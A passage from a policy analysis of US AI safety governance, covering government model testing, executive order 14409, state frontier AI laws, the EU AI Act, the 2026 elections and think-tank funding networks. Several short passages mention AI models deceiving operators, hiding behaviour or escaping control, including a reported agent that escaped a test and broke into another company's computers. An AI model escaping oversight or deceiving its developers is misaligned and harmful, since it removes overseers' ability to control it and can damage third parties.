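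Anthropic gives a similar account of its classifiers, separate systems that screen for attempts to get around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers before the company deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and their findings helped it strengthen them. It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the American center.

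Another safeguard came from work with a security agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes a classifier that the company developed with the agency to detect nuclear misuse and then applied to conversations with Claude. Anthropic says early data suggested that it worked well. A private company would have struggled to build it alone, because the people who know which nuclear questions are dangerous mostly work for governments and can't publish what they know.

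These accounts come mainly from the companies, which benefit from appearing responsible. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also supports the claim that government testers find weaknesses that developers then repair, but UK AISI was a partner in the work. The cases are still believable, because a company is unlikely to promote itself by admitting to a serious flaw.

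There is much less evidence that the center's testing has affected releases. None of these accounts describes a developer delaying or withholding a model because of what the center found. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, it was reportedly responding to a finding by Amazon's researchers. Most of the center's evaluations are confidential, so its findings may have delayed a release privately, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

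### Thirty people and $10 million a year

The center had roughly 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million since 2024, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) by Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and security. Rasser puts the center's funding at roughly one-tenth of what its British counterpart spends. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the center's allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

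The two comparisons are closer than they look. One-eighth implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. If Rasser was comparing total spending over the same period, one-tenth implies $300 million since 2024, or about $100 million a year over three years. Comparing the center's $30 million total with a single British year would be a mistake, because it would imply a British budget of $300 million a year, nearly four times the Associated Press figure. On the more sensible reading, the British institute has eight to ten times as much money each year as the center, although the leading American developers are not in Britain.

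Proposals to increase the center's budget would roughly close that gap. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year. The draft bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and given the center a basis in statute for the first time, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration, has called the center "chronically underfunded". By August, OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Even a well-funded center would place a fairly light burden on developers if it couldn't compel anyone.

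Leadership has been as unstable as funding. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then worked for the research nonprofit MITRE, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026), and was still doing both jobs in November.

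In August members of Congress began asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. On 8 November the Associated Press was still reporting that the center had stopped publishing research. By the middle of that month, however, NIST's website carried new guidance from the renamed center on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. Such guidance does not show how a particular company's model performed, and outsiders would need model reports to check whether a developer had ignored a warning.

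The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, also reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics fear that political staff could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but without a statute or a permanent director, the center has little protection against political interference.

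### Executive order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed executive order 14409, which gave the security agencies a formal role in testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a secret benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, was only one of the parties they had to consult.

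A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners, who would then have time to fix their own security weaknesses before the public, and any attackers, could use the model.

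The 30-day period was negotiated. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The May draft did not include the Commerce Secretary among the officials to consult.

Trump's order also states that this section does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service warns that the system could miss important models if major developers stay out, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems would create a target for hackers.

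The definition depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not qualify unless it was also very good at hacking. The center's agreements cover more kinds of danger than the president's order does.

The administration finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, when CBS News (2026) reported on the delay. Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the framework, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a published test. The framework sets out how companies and the government are supposed to cooperate, and without seeing it, outsiders can't tell what participating companies have agreed to.

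### Should the NSA or a civilian agency do the testing?

One argument for giving the NSA a large role is its staff, which Horizon describes as one of the government's largest pools of technical cyber talent. The NSA also already handles secrets that a civilian office would need special arrangements to see. CISA, the main civilian agency for cyber defense, had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director by the summer of 2026.

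OpenAI and others in industry still preferred a civilian agency. One reason for concern is that the NSA has a stake in the models it examines. It breaks into foreign networks as part of its work, so it might want to use a model that is good at finding software flaws, as well as defend against it. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a companion memorandum directing the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff. Officials who want to use a model soon may be less willing to recommend delaying it.

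The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to the way the order concentrates authority. The NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, and no outsider has the access needed to catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centers don't depend on money from AI developers, but several already work for the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

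Civil-liberties groups have a broader worry about treating model safety as a national-security matter. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that this approach favours executive discretion and secrecy, and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. But a civilian agency would not automatically be more open, since the government's testing center is civilian and has published little about American models.

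Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency. The center would be its technical core, and the NSA and the national laboratories would lend the agency staff. It would review models for 30 days before release and publish unclassified findings. In an emergency, it could assess a specific threat within 72 hours and impose a temporary restriction, subject to independent checks and court review. Its remedies could range from a patch for a small flaw to limits on access for a serious threat.

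Rasser argues that 72 hours is enough for a review, even though developers spend months testing their own products, because the agency would only be checking one claim about a model it had already examined. That depends on the earlier examination having been thorough, which would be difficult for an office of 30 people. Some AI safety advocates also consider the center too politicized to become a regulator. Rasser agrees that it is too politicized now, and sees this as a reason to give it fixed leadership terms and protected funding.

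The weapons laboratories are another option, since Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Splitting the work by subject, with the NSA on cyber and the laboratories on weapons, would use existing expertise well. But it could leave nobody responsible for a danger outside both subjects, such as a model that hides its behavior from its operators.

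### The American AI Security Act

Some members of Congress want to make testing compulsory. On 10 November 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or deploying substantially modified versions, and hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans.

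| | The center's agreements | Executive order 14409 | American AI Security Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical | Cyber | Cyber, biological, chemical, radiological |
| Time for review | Set by agreement | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension |
| Can a developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the government hold up a release? | No | No | Generally, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations |

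Under the bill, a developer may deploy a model if the government does not finish the required review in time. This exception protects companies from endless delay, but given the center's budget, it also means that a future administration could easily weaken the law by giving the reviewers too few staff.

Gottheimer has argued that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, he presents the bill as a way to "win the race the right way". He was using competition with China to argue for a binding duty on American developers, as proponents of the leverage argument would recommend.

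The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence less than two months before the end of the Congress. If it doesn't pass by then, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Gottheimer was already talking about working with the Senate in the next Congress. Two sponsors from different parties are a start, but they don't show that either party's leaders would accept the cost to American companies.

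### Does the testing record support the leverage argument?

The leverage argument concerns binding policy, but the center has never imposed binding requirements on anyone. Its best results came from voluntary agreements with companies. If testing counts as a success for the people who worked through national-security institutions, it is because security arguments helped keep a civilian office open under a president hostile to regulation.

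A defender could reply that companies cooperate because they expect something worse if they don't. That may well have been true after the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, which showed developers how far the administration would go. It is a less convincing explanation for their cooperation in the ordinary work of finding flaws. OpenAI got free help from skilled testers and fixed a serious problem in its product, benefits it would have wanted even with no threat of regulation.

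The British institute complicates the argument. It has no legal power over American companies, yet Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test unreleased models and safeguards. OpenAI also gave it non-public tools for its work on biological misuse, according to BrainAI Pro's summary. Britain later changed "safety" to "security" in the institute's name, so its testing has had some security framing. Still, its access suggests that a government institute with money and technical skill can get AI companies to share their models without help from the agencies that control American export licences or intelligence.

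The nuclear classifier is better evidence for involving security institutions, because it depended on knowledge that only they had. But it is evidence only about their expertise, since the National Nuclear Security Administration helped a willing company and did not order anyone to install the classifier.

If the American AI Security Act passed, a security agency would have a binding role in deciding when American companies could release their models. This would be the clearest support so far for the claim that security channels can produce domestic rules. But as MeriTalk describes the bill, reviewers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and no review would be required until a developer wanted to release or deploy it. A system that escaped its operators' control during training might cause damage before then.

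## Were other routes to AI safety policy closed?

When Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, California law already required the largest AI developers to assess the dangers of models they use only internally. State legislators had passed that requirement without help from the NSA or the defense bill. Such laws are evidence against the claim that few other channels existed, but most of them came late. An advocate choosing where to work in 2021 or 2023 had different options from one choosing in 2026, so the claim needs to be tested separately for each period.

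### Congress, 2019 to 2024

Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone in Congress was writing bills about frontier models. The best-known AI bill of the period, the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, dealt with automated decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. Its Democratic sponsors reintroduced it in 2022 and 2023, but it never got a floor vote. People who wanted a binding federal rule on catastrophic risk in those years had no civilian bill to support.

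Interest grew quickly in 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published an outline for a federal body that would license developers of the most capable models. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. In May 2024, he and three colleagues published a roadmap in which they asked for a lot of research money and left the lawmaking to committees.

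In July 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law, and a separate bill requiring testing and reporting for high-risk uses of AI. The House Science Committee approved its own bill on the institute in September. These bills had sponsors from both parties, but none reached the floor.

In October 2024 more than 60 companies and organisations, including leading AI developers, asked Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute into law by the end of the year. Despite this support, Congress didn't do so. Floor time was short in an election year, and Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected to new federal oversight of AI. The Republican platform also promised to repeal Biden's AI order, which made any bill that built on it partisan.

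Civilian bills also failed when their sponsors made security arguments. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created a Commerce Department office to review whether frontier models could help with biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The office could have kept models with inadequate safeguards off the market. The bill expired with that Congress about two weeks later. Its failure is weak evidence because the sponsors introduced the bill so late, but several of them had published the outline behind it in April.

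The claim that channels were scarce holds up fairly well for Congress before 2025, but less well outside Washington. The European Union completed its AI Act in 2024, and that August California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite heavy lobbying. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it set strict standards by model size without enough regard to whether systems were used in high-risk settings.

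### What the state laws and the EU AI Act require

Newsom set up a working group after the veto, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists only Democratic sponsors and records a final Senate vote of 29 to 8. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the law left out the "kill switch" and third-party audits included in earlier proposals.

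SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The plan must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

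The duty to report incidents is weaker, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. An agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could fall outside the law unless it had deceived its developer in a way that clearly raised the risk of catastrophe. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that amendments narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million.

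New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) went through something similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. It lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so officials could tighten the details later without another vote.

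Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and that the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. However, the audit tests compliance with the Act, which largely means following a plan that the developer wrote, so a developer with a lenient plan could pass.

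Latham & Watkins' lawyers also expect a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit. California's SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, address this by creating a voluntary state credential for verification organisations and a compulsory register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires developers to get an audit. A developer that gets one may have some protection if it is sued over harm from its model.

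The EU AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers of the group. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order its developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, includes loss of control among the risks to assess. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU Act with the California and New York laws as rules that mainly make developers assess and disclose risks. That fairly describes much of the paperwork, but not the Commission's powers over models.

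| Law | What it compels | From | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors; no duty to have an audit | Registration compulsory from January 2029 | For auditors, removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
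| New York RAISE Act | Safety plan, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York, plus an annual independent audit | January 2027 for registration; January 2028 for the plan and audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

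The penalties vary widely. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine of $600 million in Europe, but only $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states. A seller could face a fine of $60 million over the assumed $30 million chip order. State fines this small probably influence developers more through publicity and the threat of tougher laws than through their cost.

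Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state frontier AI laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers sell the same models everywhere. Advocates got that result without a vote in Congress.

### What the 99–1 vote shows

The Senate's vote on 1 July 2025 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the best-known sign that the two parties agreed on more than China. Several leading technology companies wanted the moratorium, and the House had already passed a version of it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties opposed it. A compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed the day before the vote, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the moratorium.

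The margin overstates the opposition to the measure. Once it was clearly going to fail, senators who had supported it had little reason to vote for it, and even Cruz, its main sponsor, voted to remove it. Many opponents were also concerned with protecting children online, musicians' voices or states' rights. The vote was good evidence that both parties would protect the states' power to act, but it didn't show that they agreed on rules for catastrophic risk.

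Illinois is stronger evidence on that point. SB 315 set costly duties for named kinds of company and was openly about catastrophe, yet almost no one in either party voted against it. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Airia's *SB 315 Is a Governance Framework in Search of a Governance System* (2026). The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) described the law in quite neutral terms.

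Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored the AI record of every member of Congress and found that the two parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centers. National security did not stand out as an area of agreement on this measure, though similar averages can hide sharp divisions within each party.

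### The November 2026 election

Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated news story, reports that two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, two state legislators who had written major AI laws, won House seats.

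Estimates of how much AI mattered in the 2026 elections depend on what voters were asked. More than half called AI data centers a major factor (CBS News, 2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*), but Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that only 1% named AI as what drove their vote (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). These findings are compatible, since a voter can care about data centers and still choose a candidate because of prices or Trump. Buchanan's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

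Opposition to a data center is often about electricity, water or noise, so it is weak evidence of whether voters want audits of frontier models. Newsweek also found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were AI "boosters". But their party was losing that year anyway, and it is hard to say that these candidates' AI records hurt them without knowing how many Republicans who won in similar districts were also boosters.

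Campaign spending had mixed results as well. Public First, a political funding group backed by Anthropic and other supporters of stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. Its rival, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in New York even though Public First spent $15 million on him, against $8 million from Leading the Future. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) add in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks largely stayed out of general-election races, so the November results are weak evidence of what their money could do.

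Still, civilian legislation had better prospects in December 2026 than ever before. Representative Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her bill with Obernolte, to set a minimum standard and leave stronger state laws in place. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI safety caucus. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four from Republicans, and Trump could veto whatever passed.

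### The Center for AI Policy

Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, believed that safety advocates had hardly tried the direct route. His small Washington nonprofit openly lobbied Congress for mandatory rules to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. In April 2024 it published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most dangerous systems.

In essays published in 2025, Green-Lowe estimated that three people were researching US AI governance for every one advocating it, and argued that the ratio was backwards. In his view, researchers had produced plenty of sensible proposals, but few people had the job of finding sponsors for them and pressing members of Congress to act. Politicians respond to organised pressure, and AI companies were already applying it from the other side. He thought funders favoured research partly because few of their staff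 had worked in politics.

Supporters of direct advocacy also respond to the worry that safety rules would help China. They argue that a moderate rule might slightly inconvenience American strategy, which is very different from losing a war. A government mainly concerned with its lead over China could give BIS more money to pursue smugglers, or admit more foreign scientists, and still regulate domestic laboratories.

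The center ran out of money and shut down in 2025. Defenders of the national-security route can point out that no bill like the center's had advanced in about two years of lobbying, and that donors who knew the field chose to fund other work. Green-Lowe's supporters can reply that donors, rather than Congress, closed this route. If donors fund work on only one route, the others will look closed even if they are open.

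The moratorium vote and SB 53 both came in 2025, which slightly supports Green-Lowe's side. But neither involved anything as demanding as a licensing agency. Public support for transparency laws in 2025 doesn't show that Congress would have accepted the center's bill in 2024 if the center's budget had been ten times larger.

### How the defenders reply

One reply is that the federal government can override state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it conflicts with a developer's federal contracts. Trump's December 2025 order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Legal pressure can lead a state to change its law before a judge rules. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending. In Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a privacy group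 complains that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements.

The danger is real, but the security channel has not been more stable. The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule four months after Biden officials issued it, and reversed its own ban on the H20 chip after three months. SB 53 took effect weeks after Trump's order and was still in force in December 2026. A bill from Congress is the larger threat to state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) quotes the FRONTIER Act's original ban on "new substantive obligations" from states, which covered risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws. State politicians might not fight very hard to keep authority over these subjects. In November 2026, governors of both parties asked Congress to leave them room to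 govern how people use AI, but accepted that Washington should handle national-scale risks, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. A Utah Republican who had proposed his own safety bill took much the same position, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Defenders also say that state laws regulate transparency more than capability. That was largely true of the laws in force by December 2026. California didn't set a level of danger at which a developer had to stop, and it let each company choose its own thresholds. Newsom had asked experts to consider a government-verified kill switch and verification organisations stationed inside laboratories, but these were still ideas. The objection doesn't apply to the European Commission, which can order a model off the market.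 The objection also gives little support to the national-security route, because chip controls and defense bills had not limited what American laboratories could build either.

The point about exports is correct but fairly narrow. California can't stop Nvidia from selling a chip to a company in Shanghai, so state laws can't replace federal export law for people whose main worry is the spread of computing power.

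The least certain reply is that civilian laws came only after security agencies had made AI risk a respectable concern. The laws do seem to borrow from security policy. The three frontier laws use the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's reporting rule, which rested on the Defense Production Act, and the catastrophes they list resemble those government testers look for. Illinois sends its incident reports to its emergency-management and homeland-security agency. But SB 53's findings credit the governor's working group and legislative hearings. The EU was debating rules for general-purpose models in 2022, and Illinois legislators passed SB 315 six days before Trump gave the NSA its role in testing. Security officials may have supplied some of the definitions, but there is no good evidence that they got the laws passed.

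### What else the same effort might have won

Pursuing the national-security route means giving up whatever the same people and money would have achieved elsewhere. Some of the losses in other channels were close enough that more effort might have mattered. Newsom's veto was one person's decision, and in both California and New York the maximum penalty fell by about 90% between an early version of the bill and the final law. A few more experienced lobbyists might have kept the penalties higher.

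A larger campaign for laws like the RAISE Act might also have provoked a stronger response. Leading the Future raised its money to fight such laws, and its donors would have had more reason to give. Scaling up the result of one well-funded campaign therefore can't show what a larger one would have achieved.

The people and money were also hard to redirect to other routes. An analyst who understands chipmaking equipment is valuable at BIS but may be a poor campaigner in Sacramento. US tax law penalises private foundations for funding lobbying and forbids charities to support candidates, so much of the money that paid for policy research could not simply have been spent on elections. Public First spent more in one election than the $55 million Open Philanthropy first gave CSET for five years, but it drew on AI fortunes that hardly existed in 2019.

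Some advocates used both routes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 and later worked on chip security. Work on chips took time away from state bills, but contacts and technical knowledge from one could help with the other, so that time should not all be counted as a loss to state legislation.

A fair estimate would require comparing similar groups with similar budgets that chose different routes at the same time. The Center for AI Policy is the closest case, but it was much smaller than CSET, had a far more ambitious goal and lasted about two years.

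## Did the alliance with national-security policy cost advocates credibility?

CSET had far more money and better contacts than the Center for AI Policy, and critics held both against it. Since 2023, journalists, senators and a White House adviser have accused the people and groups around CSET of hiding their influence or motives, or of serving the Democrats. Some people in the AI safety community distrusted the same groups because they seemed too interested in beating China.

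### The grants and the fellows

Critics describe a network that starts with Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance it. Open Philanthropy funded three think tanks that advise the government on security: CSET, the RAND Corporation and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The table lists its grants to them of at least $1 million. The figures come from its grant pages, such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, and from those of the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, such as *Center for a New American Security — Work on AI Governance*.

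| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Founding the center | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | Probably May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
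| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Policy training and a research fund | Good Ventures |
| RAND | July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programs, including a China research center | Good Ventures |
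| CNAS | July 2022 | $5.1 million | AI governance | Good Ventures |
| CNAS | After July 2022 | $8.3 million | AI governance | Good Ventures |

These grants total about $161 million, nearly two-thirds of it for CSET. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's president in 2022 and could spend the RAND gifts at his discretion. CNAS had received smaller sums since August 2017, when it got $260,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*.

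The Horizon Institute for Public Service places experts in AI, biotechnology and similar fields in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows in 2022, and Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. In a job advertisement from early 2026, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to place another 35 that year. Applicants for the next round could expect to join more than 100 fellows and alumni, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress, a similar program, placed 15 technologists in Congress in 2026, and its *Where They're Serving* lists export controls among the subjects they would advise on.

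### How much was hidden?

Politico brought the network to wide attention in October 2023 with *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI, worked in Blumenthal's office while the senator was planning his licensing body.

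Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, thought paying fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, and he wanted full disclosure.

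Two details support the charge of concealment. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several people in another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked them to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal was unfinished. The other detail concerns Horizon. A 2022 document said its fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, though fellows did not have to hold any particular worldview. By the time Politico looked, Horizon's website no longer mentioned that interest, and Horizon said it did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI.

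Defenders reply that the funding was public. This is largely true for the think tanks, since anyone could look up the size and purpose of most grants, and often the date and responsible officer for the larger grants. Horizon also named its fellows and their placements on its website, which was one of Politico's sources.

The reply is weaker when applied to Horizon's own funding. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson would not tell Politico how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, and Horizon did not answer a question about Open Philanthropy's share of its budget. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, Horizon received $7.5 million through National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage charitable accounts for donors, so the filings do not show who gave the money.

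Later reporting connected the fellows to chip policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at BIS. It also says that Senator Banks hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not say whether the fellow worked on the bill, so the article shows only that the fellow had an opportunity to influence it. Its information about the other two fellows came from profiles that Horizon published.

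The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used public-records requests to trace how Matheny, then in the White House, hired Ben Buchanan from CSET. Buchanan was hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying his salary and the government reimbursed the university every month, so he worked at public expense, unlike the congressional fellows whose salaries came from Horizon. Buchanan said he had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

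Defenders also say that the network gained influence because it had knowledge that Washington lacked. Even critics told Politico that a shortage of technical staff explained much of the network's growth. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written to recommend Horizon to donors, puts the share of new AI PhDs who enter government below 1%. CSET had published more than 120 reports by the time of its third large grant, according to The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper. The shortage of expertise explains why offices wanted the help, but it doesn't answer Skaggs, because fellows could disclose every funder without losing any of their knowledge about chips.

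### Did they mean what they said about China?

Critics accuse advocates of insincerity for arguing in public about beating China while their own concern was catastrophe. Someone can favour chip controls both because they weaken the Chinese military and because they slow the spread of dangerous AI, but mention only the first reason to a senator. The senator has been told nothing false, but may still feel deceived on learning the second reason. In one online discussion among effective altruists, a participant suggested presenting location tracking for chips simply as a way to make other countries respect American law. That would honestly describe one purpose of the tracking, but advocates would be choosing the description partly to avoid mentioning their concern about dangerous AI.

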